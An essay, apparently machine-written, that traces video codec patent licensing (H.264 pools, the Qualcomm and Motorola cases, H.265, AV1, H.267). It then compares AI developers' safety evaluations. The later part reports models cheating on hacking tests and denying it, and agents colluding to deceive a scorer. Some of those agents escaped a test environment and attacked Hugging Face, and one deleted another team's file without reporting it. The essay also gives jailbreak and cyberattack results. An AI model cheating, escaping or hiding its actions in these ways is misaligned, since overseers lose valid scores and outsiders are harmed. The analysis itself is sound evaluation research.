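Bankoski and colleagues, Google engineers who favour royalty-free codecs, report that most patent owners supported the plan for a free profile, but several refused to license their patents without charge. The common patent policy allowed owners to ask for a reasonable fee, so it did not require the team to remove the methods those patents covered. A profile with fees could go ahead as long as no owner refused to license at all, but a free profile needed the consent of every owner whose patents it used.

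Telenor chose not to patent its contributions to H.264, but companies using the standard still needed licences because others held patents on the rest of the design.

MPEG tried again in 2011 with a call for a royalty-free internet codec. One of the three submissions was a restricted version of the H.264 Baseline profile, and some patent owners again refused to license it free. The cable industry's research organisation reported that this version had not been widely adopted, partly because of licensing (CableLabs, 2014). The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, had a similar dispute over video calls in web browsers. It wanted one codec that every browser would support, but ended up requiring both the restricted H.264 profile and Google's VP8.

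### One pool for most of the patents

Manufacturers still needed a practical way to license the rest of H.264. In June 2003, companies began to form a patent pool, which licenses many owners' patents as one package. MPEG LA, a private firm independent of MPEG, administered the pool.

Many manufacturers waited for the pool to announce its fees before they committed to H.264. They could still choose older or proprietary formats, including Microsoft's, so the companies setting the fee had to attract patent owners without driving manufacturers away. In November 2003, six months after ITU-T approved H.264, they announced a fee of 20 cents per codec after the first 100,000 units, and 10 cents above 5 million. Annual payments were capped, initially at $3.5 million. The table shows what a manufacturer would have paid under that cap.

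| Codecs sold in a year | Fee | Average per codec |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $0 | 0 cents |
| 1 million | $180,000 | 18 cents |
| 10 million | $1.48 million | 14.8 cents |
| 100 million | $3.5 million | 3.5 cents |

The pool divided royalties by counting patents. An owner of one patent in a hundred received 1 per cent, whether the patent covered a central method or an option that hardly anyone used. This avoided arguments about how much each patent was worth, but it gave owners of unusually important patents a reason to stay out.

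By the time of the Microsoft trial in 2012, the pool had 26 patent owners, more than 2,400 patents worldwide and over 1,100 licensees. H.264 had spread widely despite its fees, so most manufacturers evidently found a known, capped price from one seller acceptable.

The pool could not force anyone to join. Motorola helped to negotiate the fees and approved the announcement, but in July 2004 it decided not to join. A company that stays out still benefits when low pool fees help the standard to spread, and it can demand its own royalty later.

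Fees for distributing video were less popular than fees for devices. CableLabs (2016) reported that charges per subscriber and per title had deterred many cable operators. TV Tech's *MPEG LA Frees H.264* reported that MPEG LA promised in 2010 not to charge, during the life of the licence, for internet video that viewers watched free. Many people saw this as a response to Google's release of VP8 as free software earlier that year, which suggests that an outside competitor could limit the pool's fees.

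The licence terms kept changing long after engineers had finished the standard. According to Streaming Media's *H.264 Streaming Fees*, large subscription services used to pay at most $100,000 a year. Via, which now administers the pool, lists a fee of $4.5 million for the largest services taking new licences from 2026. Existing licensees keep their old terms. Via contacted unlicensed companies directly in 2025 but made no public announcement, so some may have missed the chance to sign at the old price.

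### Qualcomm's undisclosed patents

The common policy depends on participants disclosing their patents. The chip maker Qualcomm took part in the Joint Video Team from at least January 2002 but did not disclose two video compression patents from 1995 and 1996. In October 2005, it sued its competitor Broadcom, claiming that Broadcom's H.264 products infringed those patents.

Throughout the case, Qualcomm denied taking part while the team was developing the standard. Broadcom had found one public document that suggested otherwise, a membership list from December 2002 with a Qualcomm employee's email address. Near the end of the trial in January 2007, a Qualcomm witness admitted having relevant emails. Qualcomm later produced more than 200,000 further pages of documents.

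The jury found that Broadcom had not infringed the patents. The trial judge then ruled that Qualcomm had deliberately hidden them so that it could later demand licence fees from H.264 manufacturers. The judge barred Qualcomm from enforcing the patents against anyone and ordered it to pay Broadcom's legal fees.

Qualcomm appealed to the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases. It argued that the Joint Video Team's written rules required disclosure only from members who made technical proposals and "encouraged" it from others. The court rejected this reading in *Qualcomm v. Broadcom* (2008). It held that "encouraged" referred to how early members should disclose, and that members also had to make their best efforts to disclose, which Qualcomm had not done. Members had treated disclosure as a duty, and Sullivan had discussed the policy at every meeting.

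The duty covered any patent that "reasonably might be necessary" to follow H.264. Qualcomm argued that the jury's verdict proved its patents were not necessary. The judges could not reconcile this with Qualcomm's decision to sue Broadcom for following the standard. They did narrow the penalty, because Qualcomm's misconduct concerned only H.264. Qualcomm could not enforce the patents against H.264 products, but it could still enforce them against other products.

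The penalty was severe enough to deter other companies, but it came five and a half years after the standard, and the concealment might have succeeded without one membership list. The written rule was also so vague that the parties spent years disputing it. A plain requirement for every participant to disclose would have been easier to enforce, but it would not bind a company that took no part in the committee.

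### What Motorola's patents were worth

Motorola had declared its H.264 patents and promised reasonable terms. In October 2010, it asked Microsoft for 2.25 per cent of the price of each product that used H.264, which would have been $4.50 on a $200 games console. Microsoft sued, and Judge James Robart had to decide what "reasonable" meant.

The US District Court for the Western District of Washington based its answer on the patent pool. An expert for Microsoft calculated what Motorola would have earned if its 63 patents, and 89 others from outside the pool, had been added at the existing fees. The result was 0.185 cents per unit. Members of a pool also gain access to one another's patents, and Robart had little evidence of what that was worth. But Microsoft had said that it paid the pool about twice as much as it received, so Robart treated access as worth twice the royalty:

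0.185 + (2 × 0.185) = 0.555 cents per unit.

For the $200 console, Motorola's demand was about 800 times this amount.

The second term is a rough estimate. What Microsoft pays depends largely on how many copies of Windows it sells, and Robart had to assume that Google, which had bought Motorola's phone business, would value membership similarly. Other evidence supported a low figure, since all but two of Motorola's patents concerned interlaced video, which mattered little to Windows or the Xbox. Even so, Robart put the top of the reasonable range at 16.389 cents, almost thirty times the rate he chose, which shows how widely rates could vary under a promise of "reasonable" terms.

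Microsoft had estimated Motorola's demand at $4 billion, while Motorola calculated it at $137 million a year for the H.264 patents, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2013). JD Supra reported that the ruling, which also covered Motorola's Wi-Fi patents, left Microsoft paying about $1.8 million a year for both groups. This is about 1.3 per cent of Motorola's figure for the H.264 patents alone.

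Although disclosure would have prevented Qualcomm's concealment, it did not prevent this dispute. Manufacturers need to know both that a patent exists and what a licence will cost, but the common policy leaves the price to later negotiation or the courts.

### H.265 and the cost of several pools

ITU-T and its partners finished H.265 in 2013. It compressed video substantially better than H.264, but within a few years three separate pools were licensing its patents: MPEG LA, HEVC Advance and Velos Media. Technicolor negotiated its own licences, and other owners had not announced any terms.

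Several pools can leave everyone worse off, including the patent owners. In a simple example, manufacturers would make 100 million devices if the licences were free, and 25 million fewer for every dollar of total fees per device. A single pool would earn the most by charging $2 per device, and manufacturers would then make 50 million devices and pay $100 million.

Now suppose that three pools each own patents that every device needs. If the other two charge $2 between them, the third earns most by charging $1:

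$1 × (100 million − 25 million × 3) = $25 million.

If one pool charged 90 cents or $1.10 while the other two charged $1, it would earn only $24.75 million. All three pools therefore settle on $1, and the total fee rises to $3. Manufacturers make only 25 million devices, and the pools together earn $75 million instead of $100 million, because each pool gets the full benefit of raising its own fee but bears only part of the loss in sales.

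The real market was more complicated, because patent owners could belong to more than one pool and large companies could trade licences. Bankoski and colleagues wrote that, four years after H.265 was published, licensing concerns had largely stalled its use. Their employer, Google, was promoting a competing format, so they had an interest in this conclusion. H.265 eventually succeeded with high-resolution, high-contrast video, according to a 2025 market review by Streaming Media. The split between patent pools probably delayed H.265 and limited where companies used it, but they still adopted it where they needed the technology enough.

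### AV1 and the choice of an alliance

Some companies developed formats outside the formal standards bodies. Google bought a codec company, On2, and released its VP8 format free in 2010, followed by VP9 in 2013. In 2015, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Netflix and others formed the Alliance for Open Media, whose members license their essential patents free. The alliance released its first format, AV1, in 2018.

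The alliance made free licensing a condition of taking part, so a patent owner that wanted royalties could not block the plan from within. This allowed it to do what the Joint Video Team could not. The condition suited companies that earned money from video services, software or devices much better than companies that relied on licensing income. Bankoski and colleagues point out that the cost of storing and sending video was reason enough for Google, Cisco and Mozilla to assign more than 100 engineers to royalty-free codecs.

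Some companies took part in both approaches. Microsoft and Cisco helped to found the alliance while licensing patents through the H.264 pool. Microsoft had joined that pool to make H.264 widely available at a low price, and did not expect much income from it.

An alliance's promise, like a committee's disclosure rule, binds only those who agree to it. For VP8, Google needed an agreement with MPEG LA over other companies' patents. Two licensing companies, Access Advance and Avanci, now seek royalties from services that deliver video in AV1, VP9 or the ITU formats. One of Avanci's published options costs 12 to 15 cents per user per month. At the lower rate, a service with 100 million users would owe $144 million a year before discounts, compared with Via's top H.264 fee of $4.5 million. These are patent owners' claims, not court rulings, but they bring back the uncertainty the alliance wanted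 to remove.

The evidence that an alliance works faster is also weak. AV2, the successor to AV1, reached version 1.0.0 in 2026, eight years after AV1 (TechSpot, *AV2 promises 30% better compression than AV1 and costs nothing to use*, 2026). The formal bodies took seven years to get from H.265 to H.266. A formal body can include more of the companies whose patents matter, and an alliance can demand more from its members, but neither can control a patent owner that stays outside.

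### H.266 and the search for its successor

ITU-T and its partners completed H.266, also called Versatile Video Coding (VVC), in 2020. It compresses better than H.265 but has not replaced the older formats. Even MC-IF, an industry forum that promotes H.266, expects companies to combine it with AV1 and older codecs, which they still need for existing devices. Streaming Media's market review found that neither H.266 nor AV1 had an application that made it indispensable, as high-resolution video had made H.265.

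Ownership of the patents is also still changing. In August 2026, Dolby bought a portfolio of H.266 patents from Florida Atlantic University (Butts, 2026, *Dolby Acquires VVC Patents From Florida Atlantic University*). A manufacturer can therefore have to deal with a different owner years after the committee finished its work.

The Joint Video Experts Team, in which ITU-T works with ISO and IEC, has begun work on a successor to H.266, often called H.267. In October 2025, the team reviewed early results and agreed that a new codec could significantly improve on H.266 without being more complex, according to Streaming Media's *AI Helps InterDigital Reach Beyond VVC*. It issued a formal call for proposals in July 2026.

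The contest will include conventional and neural-network methods. Viewers will judge clips in seven categories, most of them new to codec testing, including games and video made by ordinary users. Some tests limit how long an encoder may run, unlike the H.264 verification tests of 2003.

Companies had to register by 1 September 2026 (ITU's *Beyond VVC*). The main package of compressed clips was due at the end of October, and a second is due in mid-December. The team will evaluate the proposals in Brisbane in January 2027, so there are no results yet. MPEG expects a first test model in the second half of 2027 and a finished standard by the end of 2029. It describes the contest as probably the largest ever held to start a new video compression standard. The announced criteria include compression, new functions and the cost of building encoders and decoders, but not licence fees, so the team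 will probably choose its basic design before manufacturers know what they will have to pay to use it.

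## 2023 to 2026: why developers' safety evaluation results are hard to compare

Every company in the H.267 contest has to compress the same clips under the same rules, so if one codec's pictures look better, the judges can credit the codec. AI developers have no such arrangement. OpenAI published its first policy on dangerous abilities in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In these policies, a company names the abilities that worry it and the level at which it has to act. When a developer releases a new model, it usually publishes a report, called a system card, on the tests it ran and the safeguards it added.

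The results in these reports can have three different problems. A result is not reproducible if another team follows the same procedure on the same model and gets a different answer. Two results are not comparable if they differ because the tests differed. A result has little validity if it does not predict what would happen when somebody used the model against a real target. The codec committees faced all three problems. Laboratories got slightly different figures from the same version of the H.261 reference model, scores from separate viewing tests could not be compared, and PSNR sometimes did not match viewers' judgments of quality.

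### How three developers judge cyberattack ability

OpenAI's policy has a High and a Critical level for cyberattack ability. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks for them, at every level of severity, without human help. A model also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model, released in September, is the company's first to reach the Critical level. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, is also Critical for cyberattack and High for biological and chemical weapons, according to a passage from its card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

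Both conditions require judgment, not just a score, because somebody has to decide how many systems are "many" and which ones count as well protected. When OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out Critical ability, it based the decision on both test results and expert assessments. The headings in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) fit this approach, describing the biological tests as "used to assess" the company's levels but the cyber tests only as "used to inform the assessment".

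Google DeepMind has an alert threshold below its Critical Capability Level. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. The company has since added Tracked Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the changes, describes these levels as a trigger for assessment and safeguards when a risk is significant but not yet critical.

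Both companies use the word "critical", but each wrote its own definition, so their verdicts do not show whether GPT-6 Astra is more dangerous than Gemini 3.1 Pro, or by how much. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* treats cyber as a form of misuse, alongside weapons and manipulation, while OpenAI's first condition is about what the model can do with no person involved. The definitions may be converging. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes an "emerging industry consensus" on the main cyber thresholds.

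In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic summarises the cyber results by comparing the model with the company's other models. Mythos 5.1 did at least as well as Mythos 5 and substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost every test. This shows Anthropic's progress, but a reader who wants to compare Mythos 5.1 with GPT-6 Astra has to look at the individual tests.

Two of those tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, also appear among the published results for GPT-6 Astra. They are the two companies' closest equivalent to the codec committees' shared clips, but the clips were only one part of the common test conditions. Two companies could both run ExploitGym and still differ in everything that OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says an assessment should disclose besides its tasks: the system tested, its tools and evaluation harness, the elicitation methods, the resources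 available and the checks on the results.

### One model with many scores

GPT-6 Astra is an example of how much evaluation results depend on the choice of test. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives the model's scores on the two tests that Anthropic also uses. Irregular, an outside testing company, ran three more tests, which it describes in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

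| Test | Result for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100 per cent |
| Atomic suite | 20 of 22 challenges solved at least once |
| CyScenarioBench | 59 per cent average success |
| ExploitGym | 42.4 per cent |
| FrontierCyber, on real software and hardware | Most medium and hard challenges unsolved; no challenge solved at the top level, "Elite" |

All five results can be correct. FrontierCyber has no planted flaws, so the model may have to find one that nobody knew about. The Atomic figure is also counted more generously than the CyScenarioBench average, because one success in several attempts earns full credit.

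A company could quote ExploitBench to alarm its readers or FrontierCyber to reassure them. The perfect score is also a problem because a much stronger model could not score higher.

Scores also change when the tasks stay the same. In early 2026, Anthropic engineers ran a single Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of programming tasks, and changed only the computing resources available to the test environment. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no resource limit than with the tightest one. Under a tight limit, some attempts failed because the test computer ran out of memory, which has nothing to do with the model's ability. A 6-point gap between two companies' models could therefore come from differences in the computing resources used for their tests.

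The amount of work that testers allow the model can matter more. UK AISI measured how far models got through simulated attacks on computer networks with different budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. This makes it hard to set a threshold, because there may be no budget at which the score stops rising. A protocol can fix one budget, as the codec committees fixed bit rates, but it would be better to report scores at several budgets, so that readers can see how performance changes.

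A model's safeguards can reverse its evaluation result. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological misuse, received several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with the same underlying model but different safeguards. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version without the separate filters rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening, while versions with the full set of product safeguards refused them throughout. After SecureBio reported the early version's low refusal rate, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

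A report that gave only the name "GPT-6.2 Astra" could therefore have stated almost any refusal rate from near zero to 100 per cent. SecureBio avoided this problem by describing each version. An outsider who tests the product after release would normally see only the last one. SecureBio produced its preliminary findings four days after it first got access, and delivered its final report four days before the public release.

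### When a pass is not a solution

In a hacking task, the grader may check only for the secret string. A model can pass without breaking in, for instance by finding a published solution online.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports how much cheating inflated scores in a test by the security company Dreadnode. The company gave 23 hacking tasks to 22 models under three different instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts, one for each combination of model, task and instruction. With no warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the attempts but solved only 26.1 per cent honestly, so 37.1 per cent of the passes involved cheating. One model's score was about five times what it would have been if only honest solutions had counted.

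Dreadnode then told the models not to cheat, and in the strictest version listed the forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure. Its measure of how often models cheated fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. But four models cheated more when warned, and cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test equipment. Two developers could therefore get different results from the same tasks because one had added a warning to the instructions.

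The averages are more reliable than the results for individual models, because with a single attempt at each of 23 tasks, one lucky success raises a model's score by more than 4 percentage points. But the effect of auditing is too large to be luck. Dreadnode's figures are also consistent, since 15.4 points of cheated passes out of 41.5 is 37.1 per cent.

Earlier audits had found far less cheating. Kouremetis cites rates of 0.3 per cent from the American standards agency NIST and 3.4 per cent from a study called Meerkat. These rates can't be compared directly with each other or with Dreadnode's. NIST's is a share of all the logs of a benchmark called Cybench, while Meerkat's is a share of successful attempts only. The audits also covered different models. A shared definition of a cheating rate would remove part of the confusion with almost no effort.

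UK AISI found the same behaviour in a smaller group of models. The five leading models it tested on cyber tasks all cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Testers therefore have to examine the record of what a model did. Even this may not be enough, because human inspectors and AI judges can both miss cheating or see it where there is none. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by building opportunities to cheat into the tasks. The tester knows where each one is, so software can detect when a model uses it. The method measures how readily models take these planted shortcuts, but a model may still find others.

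Cheating has also caused harm outside a test. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) were taking part in ExploitGym. They were supposed to be isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages in search of ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Some escaped from the offline test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). A sound protocol therefore needs a secure harness, both to keep scores valid and to protect people outside the test.

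### Figures that change after publication

Developers cannot always compare their own results over time. OpenAI warns in its GPT-6 Astra card that readers should generally not compare the new scores directly with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and test data keep changing. The card therefore includes new scores for older models. These may come from later versions of those models, so they can differ from the scores OpenAI published at launch.

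This is a sensible way to compare two models within one system card, but it means that a trend line drawn from three years of system card scores may reflect changes in the grader.

Results also change when developers correct mistakes. Nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI openly revised GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had configured the evaluation wrongly. To find the error, an outsider would have had to repeat the test with the same settings, which is difficult if the tasks or the harness are private.

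These are problems of reproducibility, and a common protocol could fix most of them. It could require version numbers for the model, tasks, harness and grader, and records of the attempts that an auditor could check. Members of the International Network, the group of public testing bodies that UK AISI coordinates, already agree on part of this. According to UK AISI, they want evaluators to check their results, for example by analysing transcripts, and to report uncertainty.

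Most models generate text partly at random, so no protocol could make every run identical. A protocol would have to set an acceptable range, as the H.261 group did for inverse-DCT chips, and require enough attempts to tell whether a new result falls within it.

### Rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tried a more direct comparison. Each ran its own tests of safety and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) on the other's publicly available models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies switched off some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and they published their findings that August.

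Asking models identical questions does not settle which is better, because the ranking can depend on how answers are scored. On OpenAI's tests for invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions when they were unsure. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but gave more wrong answers. A cautious model scores poorly if the grader counts only correct answers, but it may score higher than its rivals if the grader subtracts points for false ones. The choice of scoring rule depends on what users need, so a protocol has to state the rule before anyone runs the test.

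The companies did not present the exercise as an exact comparison. Each had developed its tests while working on its own models, which it knew much better than its rival's. A codec proposer had a similar advantage when it compared its tuned design with somebody else's untuned anchor. Still, the exercise shows that two direct competitors can give each other access to their models and publish unflattering results. It involved only two companies and no common set of tests, so it is closer to the H.261 members' early exchange of results than to a contest.

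### Governments run a joint test

The International Network has gone further towards a common procedure. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes Australia's part in a joint exercise to test whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and bodies from Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part.

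The participants tested two models that anyone can download, so every laboratory could use the same version. They worked in ten languages, including English, French, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu, and translated more than 6,000 prompts. The prompts covered violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. An AI model and people both graded the answers.

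The strength of the models' safeguards varied by language, and so did the agreement between the AI grader and the human graders. The instructions were part of the problem. The participants concluded that they needed clearer guidelines for human graders, more thorough testing of the AI grader's prompt, and translations adapted to local culture. A literal translation can turn a request that is plainly criminal in one country into one that is merely odd in another, so the model is no longer being tested on the same request.

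Similarly, European laboratories found the ambiguities in the description of the sixth H.261 reference model only when they tried to program it. Gaps in a written procedure can go unnoticed until a second team uses it. The Network's exercise was therefore useful even where its graders disagreed, because the disagreements showed which parts of the procedure needed rewriting.

In a later exercise, the Network tested agents, with Singapore leading the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and UK AISI leading those on cyberattacks. The participants focused on how to run such tests and drew few conclusions about the models. South Korea and Singapore have since tested agents together for data leaks, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. These exercises do not yet amount to a regular comparison of the leading commercial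 models.

### One tester for twenty models

A single outside tester can provide such a comparison without waiting for developers to agree. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results on 17 benchmarks. One measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios in 11 test environments, and Gray Swan runs each scenario variant five times.

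In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. It would have passed a simple check of task completion, despite causing a problem for the other team.

Faisal gives the results from the lowest rate to the highest:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
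|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8 per cent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1 per cent each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0 to 19.5 per cent |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1 per cent |
| Four models with downloadable files | 16.6 to 44.1 per cent |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9 per cent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8 per cent |

The gap between the highest and lowest results is far too large to be due to chance, but smaller gaps are less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so its lead over the best Gemini 4 model, at 8.0 per cent, could be much smaller than it looks. The table is also a weak basis for ranking companies, since Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent.

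Gray Swan's results are largely comparable across models for the behaviour it tests, because it applies one method to every model. However, the company keeps its test items private to keep them out of the models' training data, so nobody else can repeat the whole test. Readers have to trust Gray Swan. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to developers. A protocol could reduce the need for trust by giving a second laboratory confidential access to the same items.

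Treating models equally is also easier when measuring cheating than when measuring dangerous abilities. Evaluators can reasonably use one standard harness to learn how agents usually behave, but to learn the worst a model could do, they need to draw out its full abilities, and one harness may suit some models better than others. In the codec contests, each company encoded the clips itself and had strong reason to do it well. A developer whose model may face restrictions if it scores too high has no such motive. A protocol for dangerous abilities would need to require equal effort, which is much harder to check than equal settings.

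The tracker's jailbreak figures, like other test results, need to be read with the number of attempts in mind. For biological misuse, 2.9 per cent of single attempts succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 per cent against Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the probability that at least one of ten would succeed is 1 − 0.971¹⁰, or about 25 per cent, for GPT-6.2 Astra and about 47 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. OpenAI also publishes results for repeated attacks, in which a model passes only if every attack fails. A reader who compared OpenAI's figure for many attempts with Gray Swan's for one would badly misjudge the model.

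### From a simulated network to a real one

The clearest recent result on cyberattack comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that security specialists reviewed the network's design and that nobody deliberately left a way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing.

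Twelve successes out of twelve are strong evidence of how the model performs on this network. If its true success rate were below 78 per cent, twelve straight successes would occur less than one time in twenty. But the result may not carry over to real attacks, for reasons that have little to do with the number of runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the network had no security team to notice the intruder, that the model's cyber safeguards were off, and that an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. Repeating the same test would not show UK AISI how the model would do against an alert defender.

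The result was still useful because it shows what the model can do without safeguards, which a developer needs to know before deciding how strong they should be. But it is a poor guide to what a customer could do with the public product. It can also understate the risk, because a criminal group could combine the model with skilled people and spend far more than $50.

The OECD article cites the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, written by more than a hundred experts, for the finding that current tests often fail to predict how models perform in the real world. Scores may be inflated, or the test may differ too much from the conditions of use. Some models also recognise that they are being tested, which makes their behaviour in a test less informative.

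Testers can narrow the gap by starting from real attacks. Google researchers examined more than 12,000 instances of AI involvement in cyber incidents and reduced them to seven typical sequences of steps. They then chose tests for the steps where AI could help an attacker most. A score on such a test has a stated connection to a kind of harm, and others can dispute that connection. The International Network has not settled whether every evaluation should be based on this kind of risk model.

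A common protocol could require realistic tools, active defenders and an explanation of how a high score could lead to harm, but it could not provide evidence that the explanation is right. When codec engineers doubted PSNR, they checked it by showing the clips to viewers. Testers cannot have a model attack a real hospital's network to check whether its score was accurate, so they must rely on past incidents and on simulations that may share the test's faults. If every developer adopted the same unrealistic test, their results would agree closely and could all be wrong.

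## Who is now writing shared rules for AI evaluation

At least twelve organisations are writing or planning rules for AI evaluation. Most of their documents cover how an evaluator should choose, run and report a test. Few contain a test that two laboratories could run on two models to get comparable results. In 1988 the members of the H.261 group promised to describe their coding schemes well enough for others to check, but they could compare results only because they also shared a reference model and a set of clips.

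### Guidance from government testers

The International Network began with principles, publishing eight points of agreement and five open questions in February 2026. According to UK AISI, besides the points about objectives, elicitation and methods, the Network agreed that evaluators should report each evaluation separately, make the main findings clear to non-specialists, and consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures. Two evaluators could follow all eight points and still choose different tasks, graders and numbers of attempts.

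The American member of the Network is CAISI, the centre for AI standards and testing at NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Its full name now appears to be the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Leong, 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*).

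CAISI had already released its own draft guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, for public comment early in the year. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST described the Network's eight points as a "preliminary consensus" that reflected much of CAISI's work. NIST also said CAISI would use the Network to advocate for American interests as well as for good measurement.

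The Network, NAAIMES for short, completed its first guidance document in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on the American draft and is meant for third-party evaluators hired by governments and businesses. It covers existing automated tests, mostly sets of questions in which a program or another AI model grades the answers.

Its most useful idea is that a fair comparison should treat scoring answers separately from obtaining them. Evaluators should always score answers with the same criteria and graders, but how they obtain the answers depends on the purpose of the test. To learn how two models respond to one particular prompt, they should hold the prompt constant. To learn the most each model can do, they may need a different prompt for each, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its ability. Codec contests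 likewise fixed the scoring but left the encoding to each company.

The guidance is also more specific than the February principles about elicitation. If an evaluator tries fifty prompts and reports the best score on the same questions, that score will be inflated partly by chance. NAAIMES therefore recommends dividing the questions into separate sets: two to five questions for exploration, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score.

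This prevents one error but can make another worse. On a benchmark of 50 questions, the final set would contain only 10 to 15. If a model has an even chance of answering each question correctly, the standard error of its score on ten questions is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10) = 0.158,

or about 16 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval would extend about 31 points either side of the score, compared with 14 points if the evaluator had used all 50 questions. Two evaluators might also reserve different questions, in which case their final scores would come from different tests. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a very large benchmark does not need such a large tuning set. A shared protocol could go further and specify which questions belong in each set.

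The Network also recommends keeping complete logs and recording the model version, the evaluation code, the settings and whether safeguards were on. It recommends recording which company hosts the model too, because two hosts can run the same model with different limits on text length or with less precise arithmetic. Even with the randomness setting at zero, a model's answers can vary with how the host groups requests.

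To catch faults of this kind, evaluators should start with a small run and check that its results are broadly consistent with the developer's published scores. The H.261 laboratories did something similar when they compared their results for the unmodified seventh reference model. But a developer's published score is a weaker reference because it may be wrong, as OpenAI's first HealthBench results for GPT-6 Astra were.

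### What the Network has left for later

The guidance does not cover agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools to carry out a long task, so it excludes most of the hacking tests that developers now use to judge their most capable models. The guidance also omits red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. NAAIMES says many of its recommendations also apply to agents, but agents raise further questions, such as how to isolate the test environment.

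The Australian government's summary, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), notes that the guidance also does not explain how to build a new evaluation or interpret a result. Two testers could therefore follow the guidance closely, get the same score and disagree about whether the model was dangerous.

The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that individual institutes have since offered answers to three of the Network's five open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, including how to build realistic environments and how to judge both the outcome and the steps that led to it. Canada's institute argued for being as open as possible about methods while withholding dangerous material, such as data on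 weapons or successful jailbreaks. France's institute advised evaluators with few resources to decide first what result would change a decision, and to begin with light tests before running deeper ones.

These papers are closer to the written contributions of a standards committee than to a finished standard. No paper in the list corresponds to the other two questions, on risk models and the flexibility of report templates. Network members plan to align on further practices, especially for agents.

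The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) started a separate effort on 12 October 2026. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it proposed to work out new practices with developers that could later inform formal technical standards. It is not seeking to impose requirements. The plan follows the British prime minister's promise in September to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems.

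UK AISI is concerned that risks now arise during development, before a company has a finished product to test. A protocol that applied only shortly before release would miss them. The order of work resembles that of the codec committees, whose engineers had mostly settled a method before formal approval began. However, the plan is less than two months old and has not yet produced an agreed practice.

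### Formal standards and European law

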